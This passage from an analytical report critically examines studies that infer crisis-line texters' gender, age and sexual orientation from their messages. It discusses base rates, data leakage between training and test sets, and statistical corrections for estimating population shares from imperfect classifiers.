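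Male and female users still differ in the topics they raise, even when everyone is writing about a crisis. In *Young males in crisis*, Hug, Kohls and colleagues (2026) studied users of krisenchat, a German crisis chat service for people up to the age of 25. Male users were less likely than female users to bring up self-harm, family problems or sexual violence, and more likely to bring up sexuality and LGBTQIA+ topics. Some of these gaps are too small to help much in inferring one person's gender. For example, 2.9% of male users reported sexual violence, compared with 6.2% of female users.

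Writing style may also make up for some of the clues lost when topics change. When Meier and colleagues masked the nouns, main verbs, adjectives and adverbs in PAN's 2017 tweets, the accuracy of their neural models fell only slightly. A study that masks words this way, or compares men and women writing about the same thing, gives a better idea of how much accuracy would remain on a crisis line.

The categories may not match either. The youngest age group in PAN's 2016 competition was 18–24, so none of those programs could have identified a child. A classifier that allows only "male" and "female" is also wrong about the 4.6% of Shout's survey respondents who chose neither, so an accuracy of 83% among men and women becomes 79% among all respondents. A reader can spot such mismatches by comparing the study's categories with the charity's.

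Language change makes old figures less reliable. Basile and colleagues' program lost accuracy when it was trained on tweets from a different year than the test tweets, though other differences between the two collections may have contributed. Chatbots could add to the problem, because a texter who uses one to help word a message may lose some of their usual style. *When Writing Style Drifts* (2026), a benchmark for identifying whether texts share an author, covers changes over time, changes of genre and writing in the AI era. The dates of the training and test data are the first thing to check, because a score from a test on later writing is more useful than one from a test on writing from the same year.

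### Different people, and what a flag then means

The mix of people also differs between Twitter and Shout, which matters even if the classifier works exactly as well as before. Suppose that its sensitivity and specificity are both 83%. The share of flagged people who have the attribute is then:

precision = (0.83 × base rate) ÷ (0.83 × base rate + 0.17 × (1 − base rate))

The table applies this to groups of 1,000 people. The first row is a balanced test like PAN's, and the others use the proportions at krisenchat and in Shout's survey.

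| Attribute | Base rate | Correct flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men, balanced test | 50% | 415 | 85 | 83% |
| Men, krisenchat | 19.9% | 165 | 136 | 55% |
| Men, Shout survey | 15.8% | 131 | 143 | 48% |
| Gay or lesbian, Shout survey | 7.4% | 61 | 157 | 28% |

Accuracy is 83% in every row, but the share of flags that are correct varies widely. In the balanced test, five out of six people flagged as men are men, compared with fewer than half among Shout's survey respondents. Of the respondents flagged as gay or lesbian, 28% would be, and this assumes 83% accuracy, which nobody has established for predicting sexual orientation from text alone.

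The same classifier would also lose to simple guessing. Answering "not a man" for every respondent would be right 84.2% of the time, and answering "not gay or lesbian" 92.6%. (These sums take the survey's proportions at face value, although texters who did not answer may differ.)

Accuracy stayed constant in the table only because sensitivity and specificity were equal. Real classifiers often do better on one group than another, so changing the mix of people changes accuracy too. *A Computational Framework for Interpretable Text-Based Personality Assessment from Social Media* (2025) describes a classifier that predicted Reddit users' gender with 89.3% accuracy. It misclassified 8.1% of the men and 14.4% of the women. Of the Shout respondents who chose male or female, 83.4% were female. With that mix and the same error rates, the classifier's accuracy would be about 87%.

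That is a small loss, but it can be much larger when the errors are more lopsided. Zaman and Garimella's model, which identified 89% of men and 50% of women, was right about 76% of the people in their study, two thirds of whom were men. With Shout's mix it would be right about 56%:

(0.166 × 0.89) + (0.834 × 0.50) ≈ 0.56

If the model had instead been better at identifying women, the same change would have raised its accuracy. A reader can do this calculation for any study that gives error rates for each group, but not from an overall accuracy figure alone.

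Even separate rates for men and women can hide differences within each group. The Reddit classifier was more likely to misclassify younger women, who are probably the largest group among Shout's texters, so its accuracy for Shout's texters could be below 87%.

### Why accuracy could also rise

People in a crisis may reveal things that they leave out of their tweets. A man who never describes himself on Twitter might tell a volunteer that his wife has left him, and a girl might say that she is 15 because the volunteer asked.

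Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs*, tested how much a language model could infer about clients from transcripts of real counselling sessions. It found evidence of the client's age in 88% of the transcripts, sex in 86%, marital status in 56% and sexual orientation in 32%.

The transcripts came with no record of the clients' true characteristics, so Wang and colleagues could not check whether the model's inferences about them were right. They instead measured accuracy on 240 invented conversations, in which one language model played a person with a known profile and another played a chatbot. When the inference model gave an answer, its first choice was right for sex in all 61 cases, for age in 87% of 113 cases and for orientation in 93% of 43 cases. The invented clients revealed their age, sex and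 orientation much less often than the real ones, so these scores do not carry over directly to the real sessions.

Still, these results make a high score plausible. If a model found evidence of the client's sex in 86% of conversations, was right in 95% of those and guessed in the rest, it would be right about 89% of clients, above the social-media average of 83%. A high score is less plausible for orientation, because the model found no evidence of it in about two thirds of the real transcripts.

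Disclosures are also common in written crisis chats, though counselling sessions may be more revealing. Krisenchat's counsellors recorded a user's gender only if the user disclosed it. Excluding its Ukrainian platform, the service had about 20,400 users in 2023, and Hug and colleagues' final sample includes 9,461 with a recorded gender, so at least 46% of users disclosed it. The true figure may be higher, because the researchers excluded many people with incomplete records. The rate was only 26% in the Indian helpline's conversations, so one crisis service's rate cannot be assumed to hold for another.

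People disclose so much to a crisis line partly because the volunteer asks about their lives, and the answers often involve family, school or a partner. Privacy alone does not explain it, because people also write to ChatGPT in private, and in Zaman and Garimella's data only about one ChatGPT message in 200 was mainly a disclosure of the user's age.

A classifier must also be able to use such answers. One PAN team in 2016 searched for phrases such as "my wife" and for "I'm" followed by a number. Rules like these should work in any type of text where people use those phrases, but a conversation about panic attacks might contain few useful words for a classifier that learned from tweets to associate "league" with men.

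Accuracy on Shout's conversations could be lower than 83%, because many of the clues available on Twitter are missing, or higher, because texters tell volunteers things they would not tweet. Social-media figures cannot show which effect is larger, so accuracy has to be measured again on Shout's own conversations, using texters whose survey answers were not used in training.

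## Results on Shout conversations, compared with simple guessing

Cahn tested the final model on Shout conversations held back from training, and compared its predictions with the texters' survey answers.

| Question | Accuracy | F1 | MCC | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the texter over 21? | 88.4% | 0.858 | 0.761 | 0.957 |
| Is the texter male? | 86.3% | 0.463 | 0.384 | 0.803 |
| Is the texter heterosexual? | 61.0% | 0.658 | 0.204 | 0.652 |

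The model's accuracy for gender (86.3%) was almost as high as for age, and higher than the average for gender in social-media studies (83%), but its MCC for gender was only half its MCC for age. The two measures differ because few of the conversations came from men, which makes high accuracy easy to reach. The base rates in the test set are needed to work out how much of the 86.3% is due to this. The thesis does not give them, but they can be calculated from the scores.

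### Recovering the base rates

To estimate the make-up of all texters, Cahn chose the cut-off that made the predicted share of each attribute equal its true share in the training data. With this cut-off, false positives and false negatives should be about equally common, because every wrong "yes" has to be balanced by a wrong "no". Cahn does not specify in the thesis whether the scores in the table use the same cut-off, so applying this reasoning to them is an assumption.

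Let p be the base rate and e the share of conversations that are false positives, which is also the share that are false negatives. Then:

accuracy = 1 − 2e

F1 = (p − e) ÷ p

Combining the two gives:

p = (1 − accuracy) ÷ (2 × (1 − F1))

For men, this is 0.137 ÷ 1.074 ≈ 12.8%. The same formula gives 41% for people over 21 and 57% for heterosexual people.

The calculation did not use the MCC, so the MCC can serve as a check on it. If false positives and false negatives are equally common, the MCC should equal (F1 − p) ÷ (1 − p). This formula gives 0.760 for age, 0.384 for gender and 0.204 for orientation, all within 0.001 of the reported values. A lopsided split would not fit those values. For example, 88 false positives and 49 false negatives per 1,000 conversations would give an MCC of about 0.393 for gender.

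The next table shows how many in every 1,000 conversations the model got right and wrong, calculated from these base rates. One column adds up to 1,001 because of rounding.

| | Over 21 | Male | Heterosexual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly flagged | 350 | 59 | 375 |
| Wrongly flagged | 58 | 69 | 195 |
| Missed | 58 | 69 | 195 |
| Correctly left unflagged | 534 | 804 | 235 |
| Majority baseline | 59.2% | 87.2% | 57.0% |
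| Model's accuracy | 88.4% | 86.3% | 61.0% |
| Gain over the baseline | 29.2 points | −0.9 points | 4.0 points |
| Balanced accuracy | 88% | 69% | 60% |

### A clear success for age, and little for orientation

Always answering "21 or under" would be wrong for 408 of every 1,000 conversations. The model was wrong for 116, which is 72% fewer errors.

It was also far more accurate when its score was very high or very low. Accuracy was 98.2% for the half of the conversations with the most extreme scores and 100% for the most extreme fifth. Accuracy for the less extreme half must have been about 79%. A tool for volunteers could show a prediction only when the score was extreme, but volunteers would then see no prediction for many texters.

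The boundary at 21 matches the age bands in Shout's survey but has no special meaning for safeguarding. Cahn's results table has no score for a boundary at 18.

For sexual orientation, the model did only slightly better than answering "heterosexual" every time. It labelled 430 of every 1,000 conversations as coming from someone who was not heterosexual, and 195 of those labels (45%) were wrong. If the 430 conversations had been picked at random, about 57% of the labels would have been wrong, so the model did better than chance, but by far too little for anyone to rely on a label.

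### Why the gender model is better than its accuracy suggests

The model did slightly worse on gender than a program that always answers "not male". It correctly identified men in 59 conversations that the program would get wrong, but mistook other people for men in 69 that the program would get right. The net loss of about ten conversations accounts for the 0.9-point difference in the table.

Yet the model had clearly learned something about gender. About 46% of the conversations it flagged came from men, 3.6 times the base rate. The AUC of 0.803 means that the model would score a randomly chosen conversation with a man above a randomly chosen conversation with somebody else about four times in five. A program that gives every conversation the same answer has an AUC of 0.5, however high its accuracy.

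Average precision, another measure in Cahn's table, supports the same conclusion. It averages precision over all possible cut-offs, weighting each by how many additional men it finds. Random scores would produce a value close to the base rate of 0.128, and the model's value was 0.443.

Whether a model beats guessing can therefore depend on the measure. Zaman and Garimella reported a weighted F1, which averages the F1 of each group in proportion to its size. Their language model scored 0.76 for gender, compared with 0.52 for always choosing the most common answer. Based on the counts above, the Shout model's weighted F1 is 0.86, compared with 0.81 for always answering "not male". The Shout model is five points better than that guess on weighted F1 but one point worse on accuracy.

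At the Indian helpline that Shah and colleagues studied, always answering "not male" would be right for 71.1% of clients with a recorded gender, so an accuracy of 86.3% there would be a substantial improvement on simple guessing.

Balanced accuracy allows a fairer comparison with the PAN competitions, which tested equal numbers of men and women. The Shout model's 69% is well below the 82% that the best programs achieved from 100 tweets per person. Part of the gap comes from the cut-off, which was set to match the true share of men rather than to maximise balanced accuracy. If the scores of men and of everyone else followed bell curves of equal width, the best cut-off would give a balanced accuracy of about 73% at the model's AUC of 0.803. That is still nine points below the best result from tweets, so the social-media figures overstate how accurately gender can be inferred on Shout.

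### Shares of texters and shares of conversations

The recovered base rates do not match Shout's survey, in which 15.8% of respondents were male and 65.5% heterosexual. This is probably mainly because the survey figures are per person, while the base rates are per conversation. Cahn copied each person's answers to all conversations from the same phone number, so someone who had ten conversations counts ten times in the test set.

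If this explains the whole difference, non-male respondents averaged about 28% more conversations than men, and non-heterosexual respondents averaged about 43% more than heterosexual respondents. Excluding very short and very long conversations may also have changed the shares.

The model was no more accurate at inferring gender than simple guessing based on the conversations in the test. It showed a gain of two points only when compared with the survey baseline of 84.2%.

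### From conversation length to a large model

Cahn tried a series of increasingly complex methods. The simplest used only how long the conversation lasted, how many messages, words and characters each side wrote, and the ratios between these numbers. The table gives the MCC for six of the methods.

| Method | 21 or under | Male | Heterosexual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length and timing only | 0.180 | 0.054 | 0.079 |
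| Weighted word counts | 0.455 | 0.249 | 0.158 |
| Small neural network | 0.518 | 0.142 | 0.168 |
| Transformer, averaging the pieces | 0.723 | 0.307 | 0.211 |
| Transformer, combining the pieces with a second transformer | 0.751 | 0.384 | 0.206 |
| The same with a larger transformer | 0.761 | 0.384 | 0.204 |

Age predictions improved at every step, most of all in the move from length and timing to word counts. Gender predictions improved less consistently. The small neural network did worse than word counts, perhaps because it had to learn 489 outputs at once, while each word-count model was trained on only one question.

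Using a second transformer to combine the pieces of a conversation then raised the MCC for gender from 0.307 to 0.384. Cahn expects demographic predictions to benefit less than others from connecting distant parts of a conversation, so this gain is larger than that reasoning would suggest. One possible explanation is that averaging dilutes a single mention of a wife or a boyfriend.

Predictions of orientation hardly improved beyond those based on word counts, and the three transformer results are almost identical. Cahn attributes this to irreducible error, meaning errors no model could avoid because the conversation lacks the necessary information or the survey answer is wrong. For example, if a texter writes only about exam stress, using a larger model adds no evidence of their orientation.

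Wang and colleagues' invented conversations offer some support for this. Their "expected exposure" is how often a language model found enough evidence to infer an attribute, multiplied by how often its first answer was right. It was 0.41 for age. For orientation, the model gave an answer in 43 of 240 conversations and was right in 93% of those, which works out to about 0.17. The model was usually right when it gave an answer, but most conversations contained too little evidence for one.

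The plateau on its own is weaker evidence. The gender score also stayed at 0.384 when the transformer got larger, so the lack of improvement at that step is not specific to orientation. The larger transformer had more layers but was still small even by the standards of 2020. Cahn also acknowledges that training may have focused less on the hardest questions, because one model had to learn so many at once.

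Training the model further on one question at a time could test that explanation. In the thesis, doing this with the small neural network raised the MCC from 0.428 to 0.467 for whether texters found the conversation helpful, but nobody tried it for orientation. A lack of information is probably the main problem, but an MCC of 0.204 is not an upper limit for a better model.

### Three rare categories

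Liu and colleagues report much higher figures, for categories that apply to far fewer people. The fourth column below gives the accuracy of always answering "no", assuming that each category made up the same share of the validation data as of the survey.

| Category | Reported score | Share in survey | Always "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 or under | 95.75% | 6.63% | 93.4% |
| Autism diagnosis | 95.33% | 6.18% | 93.8% |
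| Non-binary gender (including trans men and trans women) | 95.92% | 4.94% | 95.1% |

If the scores are plain accuracies, they beat guessing by only 2.4, 1.5 and 0.9 points. But the paper calls them weighted accuracies, meaning the average of the accuracies for each class. On that measure, always answering "no" would score 50%, and the results would be extremely good by comparison.

Under the class-averaged reading, the models must have identified at least 91.5% of the children, 90.7% of the autistic texters and 91.8% of the non-binary group, because even a specificity of 100% would require sensitivities that high. Under the plain reading, they could have identified as few as 36%, 24% and 17% of these groups.

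The models would still have some value if the reported figures were plain accuracies. If false positives and false negatives were equally common, the MCCs would be about 0.66, 0.60 and 0.57, all well above Cahn's result for gender. When a category is rare, a gain of one or two points in accuracy over simple guessing can mean that a model has learned a lot.

Weighted accuracy may also have a third meaning, because Liu and colleagues cite Mosley (2013) for the term. That work, *A balanced approach to the multi-class imbalance problem*, introduced Class Balance Accuracy, a measure that can never exceed either the average sensitivity or the average precision over the classes. If they used this measure, a score of 95.33% for autism would mean that the model found more than nine in ten autistic texters and that more than nine in ten of its flags were correct. That is hard to believe unless nearly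 all autistic texters revealed their autism while texting about something else.

The paper's other results do not make clear which measure "weighted accuracy" refers to. Liu and colleagues also trained a model to sort messages into six stages of a conversation and report a weighted accuracy of 87.75%. Their accuracies for the six stages average 89.1%, so the overall figure is not a simple average over the stages. It could be plain accuracy only if nearly two thirds of the messages belonged to the stage with the lowest score. Mosley's stricter measure would fit more easily, but the figures may also come from different test runs. The paper does not include the counts of correct and incorrect predictions for each category that would resolve this.

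The demographic scores may also be somewhat too high because they come from validation data, which developers normally use to choose a model's settings. Liu and colleagues tried combinations of four learning rates, three training lengths and four batch sizes, and kept the one that worked best. If they made that choice using the same validation data, the winning combination may have scored well partly by luck.

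They conclude that their model should predict other survey answers with similarly high accuracy. Cahn's results for orientation, from the same body of conversations, are a strong reason to doubt this. The three categories were probably easier to infer than most, because the clues could be as direct as a stated age or the word "autistic".

### Whether the models had already met the texters

People often text Shout more than once. Shout (2021) reports that its first 500,000 conversations came from 213,262 texters, or about 2.3 conversations each. By April 2024 the average was about three, based on Imperial College London's totals of nearly 2.5 million conversations and more than 830,000 texters.

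This could inflate the scores of both studies. If researchers divide conversations at random, one person's conversations can end up in both the training data and the test set. Suppose a texter has three conversations and 80% of all conversations go into training. If one of the three is in the test set, there is a 96% chance that at least one of the others is in the training data. The model might then link details such as a sick greyhound and a strict stepfather to that texter's age, and predict it correctly when the same details come up again, without having learned anything about age in general.

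Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017), in *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning*, measured this effect using software that recognised activities such as walking and sitting from 30 people's phone sensor data. When they mixed everyone's records before dividing them into training and test sets, the error rate was about 2%, even with data from only two people. When they tested the software only on people it had not trained on, the error rate was 27% with two people and 7% to 9% with 30.

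Almost half of the relevant studies that Saeb and colleagues reviewed made the mistake of mixing the same people's records in this way. *Estimating blood pressure from the electrocardiogram* (2025) found the same inflation in heart recordings and noted that researchers often do not document how they divided their data.

Cahn describes a hidden test set but does not say whether all of a texter's conversations were kept together in either the training data or the test data, and neither do Liu and colleagues. The same texters could therefore appear in both sets in either Shout study, but this is not established.

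If some texters appeared in both the training and test data, the reported accuracy could easily be a little too high without anyone noticing. Suppose that 40% of the test conversations came from such texters, and that the model was right about 95% of those conversations and 84% of the rest. Its overall accuracy would be 88.4%, the same as Cahn's figure for age, but its accuracy for new texters would be 84%.

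There are two reasons to think that any inflation was limited. First, Saeb and colleagues found that the gap shrank as the number of people grew, because individuals became harder to recognise, and Shout's data include thousands of texters. Second, recognising individuals would have helped the model predict their orientation, since their copied survey answers were the same in all their conversations. The model predicted orientation poorly, which suggests that it did not often recognise individuals. The risk may be greater for Liu and colleagues' rare categories, where a few frequent texters could account for a noticeable share of the examples.

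The score for new texters matters most for extending the survey. Cahn copied each answer to every conversation from the same number, so any conversation still without an answer comes from a number that never supplied one, and the model has no labelled conversations from that texter to learn from. A proper test would keep all of a phone number's conversations together, in either the training data or the test set. Little warns in *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies*, a reply to Saeb and colleagues, that this would not solve every problem. At Shout, even a test on new texters could include only people who had answered the survey.

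## Estimating the make-up of all texters from imperfect predictions

Cahn's gender model is too unreliable to label individual texters, but it could still help estimate how many conversations come from men. To estimate the total, it is enough to know how many wrong flags to expect, without knowing which flags are wrong.

### Why counting the flags gives the wrong share

The obvious method is to run the classifier on every conversation and count how many it flags. Based on the counts recovered from Cahn's scores, the model flags about 46% of conversations with men and 8% of the rest. The table applies these rates to collections with different shares of men.

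| True share of men | Share that the model would flag |
|---|---|
| 0% | 7.9% |
| 5% | 9.8% |
| 12.8% | 12.8% |
| 25% | 17.4% |
| 50% | 27.0% |

Counting the texters flagged as men gives the right total only when men make up 12.8% of texters, as they do in the test data. Below that share, false flags outnumber misses and the count is too high, while above it the reverse is true. A rise of ten percentage points in the share of men raises the share flagged by less than four points, so a simple count would hide most of any difference in the share of men between texters who answer the survey and those who don't.

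Epidemiologists already knew this problem from medical screening. Rogan and Gladen, in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), call the frequency of positive tests "a bad estimate" of how common a disease is. Forman, in *Counting Positives Accurately Despite Inaccurate Classification* (2005), found the same with software that sorts documents by topic. One classifier had an F1 of nearly 0.90 in ordinary testing, but its counts were consistently too high or too low when the mix of documents differed from the mix in training. Choosing a cut-off that balances false positives and false negatives does not help, because they balance only for one particular mix.

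### The standard correction

Flags come from people who have the attribute and from people who don't. The false positive rate is the share of the second group that the classifier flags, or 1 minus the specificity. Then:

predicted share = sensitivity × true share + false positive rate × (1 − true share)

Solving for the true share gives:

true share = (predicted share − false positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false positive rate)

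If the gender model flagged 17.4% of a new collection, the corrected estimate would be (17.4 − 7.9) ÷ (46.1 − 7.9), or about 25%, as in the table.

Rogan and Gladen published this correction for screening tests, and Forman proposed it for text classifiers under the name "adjusted count". Others had also derived it before Forman, according to *Semi-Automated Estimation of Weighted Rates*.

The correction works badly when the sensitivity is close to the false positive rate, because it divides by the difference between them, and dividing by a small number magnifies any error in the other figures. If the two rates are equal, the flags contain no information about the true share.

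Even with a good test, a corrected estimate can be very uncertain if researchers have measured the test's error rates on too few people. In *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, Edwards, Zivich and colleagues describe 225 pregnant people in East Africa who took a rapid HIV test. Twelve tested positive, or 5.3%. Correcting for the test's errors reduced this to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. About four fifths of the variance came from uncertainty about the test's specificity, which an earlier study had measured on only 32 people without HIV.

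Forman tested the correction on 21 topic-sorting tasks, with the share of positive documents ranging from 5% to 95%. It did well when the classifier was trained on 200 positive examples, but badly with only ten. A method that uses the classifier's scores without a cut-off did better overall. It finds the mixture of typical positive and typical negative scores that best matches the scores of the new documents. With 50 or more positive training examples, its estimates were off by about two percentage points on average.

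### Cahn's noise model

Cahn arrived at a version of the correction that needs one measure of quality instead of two. It assumes that each prediction is either right, with probability m, or a random guess that follows the mix in the training data. If 80% of the training conversations were with women, the guesses would be "woman" 80% of the time. The expected result is a weighted average:

expected predicted share = m × true share + (1 − m) × training share

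The model predicts "woman" for a woman with probability m + (1 − m) × training share, and for anyone else with probability (1 − m) × training share. These probabilities differ by m, so this is Rogan and Gladen's correction with error rates that depend on the training share.

Cahn used the MCC as the value of m after simulations showed that the two were nearly identical. This also follows from algebra, because the MCC equals sensitivity minus the false positive rate whenever the predicted share matches the true share, and Cahn set the cut-off so that the two shares matched in the training data.

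Rearranging the formula shows what the correction does:

true share = training share − (training share − predicted share) ÷ m

The correction enlarges the gap between the survey figures and the model's raw count to offset the model's tendency to reproduce the mix of groups in its training data.

Cahn tested this on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with a deliberately weak neural network trained to recognise fives. Cahn removed examples from the training images until 24.77% were fives, compared with 8.92% of the test images. The formula predicts that a network with an MCC of 0.79 will label about 12.2% of the test images as fives, and one with an MCC of 0.50 about 16.8%. Cahn paused ten networks at different points in their training, and the number of images they labelled as fives followed the predicted line. In another test, with 500 samples of 500 images each, the predicted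 line was almost the same as the line of best fit.

This is good evidence that the arithmetic works when only the mix changes. But people who answer a survey may also write differently from people who ignore it. The digit test could not reveal errors caused by such a difference, because removing images does not change what the remaining fives look like.

### What Cahn estimated for Shout

The table gives the main results. The survey column covers conversations with texters who answered the question, and the last column gives Cahn's 99% confidence interval for all conversations.

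| Group or answer | Survey | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Women and girls | 80.3% | 73.6–74.8% |
| Under 18 | 33.9% | 28.9–29.5% |
| White | 89.4% | 80.7–83.1% |
| Asian | 3.9% | 4.6–6.4% |
| ADD or ADHD | 7.1% | 2.4–4.5% |
| Found the conversation helpful | 85.0% | 45.5–46.5% |

The central estimate for women is 74.2%, which would mean that they answer the survey more readily than men. The same applies to under-18s, who made up 27.2% to 28.0% of the conversations without a survey answer. Cahn also found that the survey over-represents gay, lesbian and bisexual texters and under-represents heterosexual ones, but did not give corrected shares for these groups.

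These figures count conversations, not people, and come from a project that excluded very short and very long conversations.

The fall in helpfulness from 85% to 46% is a reason for caution about the method. It could be real, since people who found a conversation unhelpful may not bother with a questionnaire. But it is equally plausible that many texters who skip the survey also leave without a thank-you, and that a model trained on respondents misclassifies their abrupt endings as dissatisfaction. Cahn warns that the confidence intervals may be misleading when participation bias is very large.

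### How much depends on m

The thesis does not give the share of women the model predicted before correction. It must have been about 77.96%, given the corrected estimate of 74.2% and an MCC of 0.384. That MCC is for predicting "male", but the one for "female" should be close. The uncorrected share is 2.35 points below the survey figure, and the correction widens the gap to 6.1 points.

| Value of m | Gap after correction | Estimated share of women |
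|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 7.8 points | 72.5% |
| 0.384 | 6.1 points | 74.2% |
| 0.45 | 5.2 points | 75.1% |

Cahn's interval treats m as known exactly. The estimate stays within 73.6% to 74.8% only if m lies between about 0.35 and 0.43. It could easily fall outside that range, because Cahn measured the MCC on survey respondents and then applied it mostly to people who had not responded. Cahn acknowledges in the thesis that the intervals leave out errors in the noise model and recommends adding a term for the uncertainty in the MCC.

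The share of women is lower than in the survey in every row of the table, so the exact value of m affects the size of the bias but not its direction. "Roughly 72% to 75%" is a fairer summary than the published interval, even before allowing for other sources of error.

The age estimate is less sensitive because the model was much better at predicting age, with an MCC of 0.761 for a boundary at 21. If it was about as good at 18, an error of 0.1 in m would move the estimate for non-respondents by less than one percentage point. The correction multiplies the gap by almost five for sexual orientation (MCC 0.204) and by nearly six for white texters (MCC 0.172). The large difference in the table for white texters therefore comes from a raw difference of little more than one point.

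### An uncorrected count of autistic texters

Liu and colleagues ran their three models on the whole dataset and took the share of conversations flagged as the true share, without correcting it. They concluded that the survey over-represents all three groups, and reported that autistic and non-binary texters were over-represented by a factor of five. The factor calculated from their figures is 4.8 for autism (6.18% in the survey and 1.28% predicted) but only 3.1 for non-binary gender.

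Whether the correction supports them depends on what "weighted accuracy" means. The last two columns below give the highest true share compatible with the predictions under each reading, assuming the validation data had the same mix as the survey.

| Category | Survey | Predicted | Maximum if the score is a class average | Maximum if it is plain accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 or under | 6.63% | 4.35% | 4.8% | 12.1% |
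| Autism diagnosis | 6.18% | 1.28% | 1.4% | 5.2% |
| Non-binary gender | 4.94% | 1.60% | 1.7% | 9.2% |

If the 95.33% score for autism is a class average, sensitivity minus the false positive rate is 0.907. With no false positives, the true share would be 1.28% ÷ 0.907 ≈ 1.4%, and any false positives would make it lower.

That leaves very few autistic texters among those who skipped the survey. If 13.75% of conversations had a survey and 6.18% of those were with autistic texters, autistic respondents account for 0.85 of the 1.4 percentage points. The remainder is at most about 0.65% of the conversations without a survey, a tenth of the share among respondents. Autistic texters would then have completed a survey for at least 60% of their conversations, compared with about 13% for other texters. If the model wrongly flagged just five in every 1,000 people without autism, almost no autistic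 texters would be left among the non-respondents.

So large a difference in willingness to answer the survey is hard to believe. A more plausible explanation is that respondents who disclose a diagnosis in the survey are also more likely to have mentioned it to the volunteer. The model would then identify autistic respondents easily but miss many autistic texters who didn't answer it.

Under the plain reading, the model's errors could explain almost all of the gap between its 1.28% and the survey's 6.18%. If it found only 24.4% of autistic texters and flagged nobody else, the true share would be 1.28% ÷ 0.244 ≈ 5.2%. A few false positives would lower this estimate considerably. With five per 1,000 conversations and the same detection rate, the true share would be 2.3%.

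On the plain reading, the true share for the other two categories could even be higher than in the survey, so we can't tell the direction of the bias without the counts of right and wrong predictions. Cahn's corrected estimate for ADHD is also well below the survey figure, which makes it somewhat more plausible that autistic texters are over-represented. But this estimate comes from the same conversations and relies on the same assumption about errors, so it is not independent confirmation.

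A similar problem arose in *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of an automated checker for AI agents that carry out transactions. The checker caught only about a fifth of the known types of failure, and the paper warns that a rate close to zero from such a detector does not show how common failures are. It also warns against using a sensitivity measured for types of failure to correct a count of individual messages. For the same reason, analysts should not use a sensitivity measured per conversation to correct an estimate of the share of Shout's texters who are autistic.

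### The assumption that errors are equal

Every corrected figure in this section depends on the model having the same error rates for respondents and non-respondents, which nobody can check directly without the missing answers.

A small violation would be enough to account for the whole estimated difference for women. Under Cahn's noise model, about 87.9% of conversations with women get the prediction "woman". If that rate were three points lower across all conversations, at 84.9%, and the false positive rate were unchanged, the model's raw share of women would be 77.96% even if the true share were 80.3%. There would then be no participation bias to correct.

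Error rates could differ, for example, because people who decline to describe themselves in a survey may also reveal less in conversation, and those in a hurry may write less. Cahn was partly protected against this because the model's first stage of training included non-respondents' conversations, but the model never learned how their writing relates to their age or gender.

Edwards, Cole and colleagues (2023) studied when it is safe to assume that error rates are the same in every subgroup. If the people used to measure the error rates are a simple random sample of the population of interest, the corrected share has little bias, even if error rates vary between subgroups. Otherwise, assuming equal error rates produced biased estimates, and researchers need to account for the differences. Shout's respondents chose to answer, so they are not a random sample.

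One partial remedy is to measure error rates separately for different kinds of conversation, such as short and long ones or those on different topics, and then weight each rate by how common that kind is among all conversations. This would help with differences that Shout records, but not with a texter's reluctance to disclose something.

Shout's data would also allow an indirect test, because volunteers recorded the issues discussed. Researchers could train a model on respondents alone, use it to estimate how often non-respondents discussed self-harm, and compare the estimate with the volunteers' records. A poor match would be a strong warning that gender errors also differ between the two groups, though a close match would not prove that they are equal. Cahn's account of participation bias includes no such test.

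Researchers in other fields make the same assumption, sometimes more openly. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a language model to judge whether pairs of comments on scientific papers made the same point, and corrected the totals with Rogan and Gladen's formula. The researchers had measured the model's error rates on comparisons that involved AI reviews, then applied them to pairs of human reviews as well. They call this "a plausible but untested assumption", which would also fairly describe the one behind the Shout estimates.

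### Newer ways to count with machine-made labels

Language models have made the problem common, because researchers now use them to label far more texts than people could read. Some recent papers use the 1978 formula again. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to models that grade other models' answers, and gives a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in both error rates. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out the same estimator, with error rates measured on a separate set of correctly labelled cases. Such an interval for Shout would be wider than Cahn's and would reflect the uncertainty better.

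*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) repeats a warning from epidemiology against using the formula indiscriminately. The correction divides the variance of the raw count by the square of the difference between sensitivity and the false positive rate. With Cahn's MCCs, this multiplies the variance by about 1.7 for age, 7 for gender and 24 for orientation. Shout has enough conversations to offset much of this random error, but more conversations would not reduce the error from a wrong value of m.

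A second family of methods, prediction-powered inference, combines predictions for everyone with true answers for a few. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) gives an overview. For a simple share, the basic version is:

estimate = predicted share of everyone + (true share − predicted share) in the labelled sample

If the basic method were used to estimate the share of women among Shout's texters, with survey respondents as the labelled sample, the term in brackets would be about zero, because Cahn chose the cut-off to make it zero. The estimate would be 78.0%, compared with 80.3% from the survey and 74.2% from Cahn's correction. The method assumes that the labelled people are a random sample, but the survey respondents were self-selected, so there is no reason to expect this estimate to be better than the other two.

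Another approach, design-based supervised learning, remains valid however biased the predictions are. According to *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), it requires only that each text's probability of getting a human label is known and not too close to zero. Researchers know that probability when they choose which texts to label. At Shout, however, labels exist only for texters who chose to answer, and nobody knows how likely a given texter was to do so.

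Using the predictions better does not remove this obstacle. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) finds that keeping a language model's probabilities, rather than only its most likely answer, can make the final estimates more precise. Forman had rejected simply adding up a classifier's probabilities because they depend on the mix in the training data, and Cahn tried methods based on probabilities without success. *Beyond Hard Labels* combines the probabilities with human labels, which again have to come from a suitable sample.

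*Counting Under Disagreement* (2026) describes a method by Egami and Shin that needs no true labels. It estimates the error rates of three or more models from how they agree and disagree, assuming that their errors are independent given the true label and the recorded features of the text. That assumption is doubtful for crisis messages. If a woman writes only about a football match and a lost job, several models may well mistake her for a man for the same reason.

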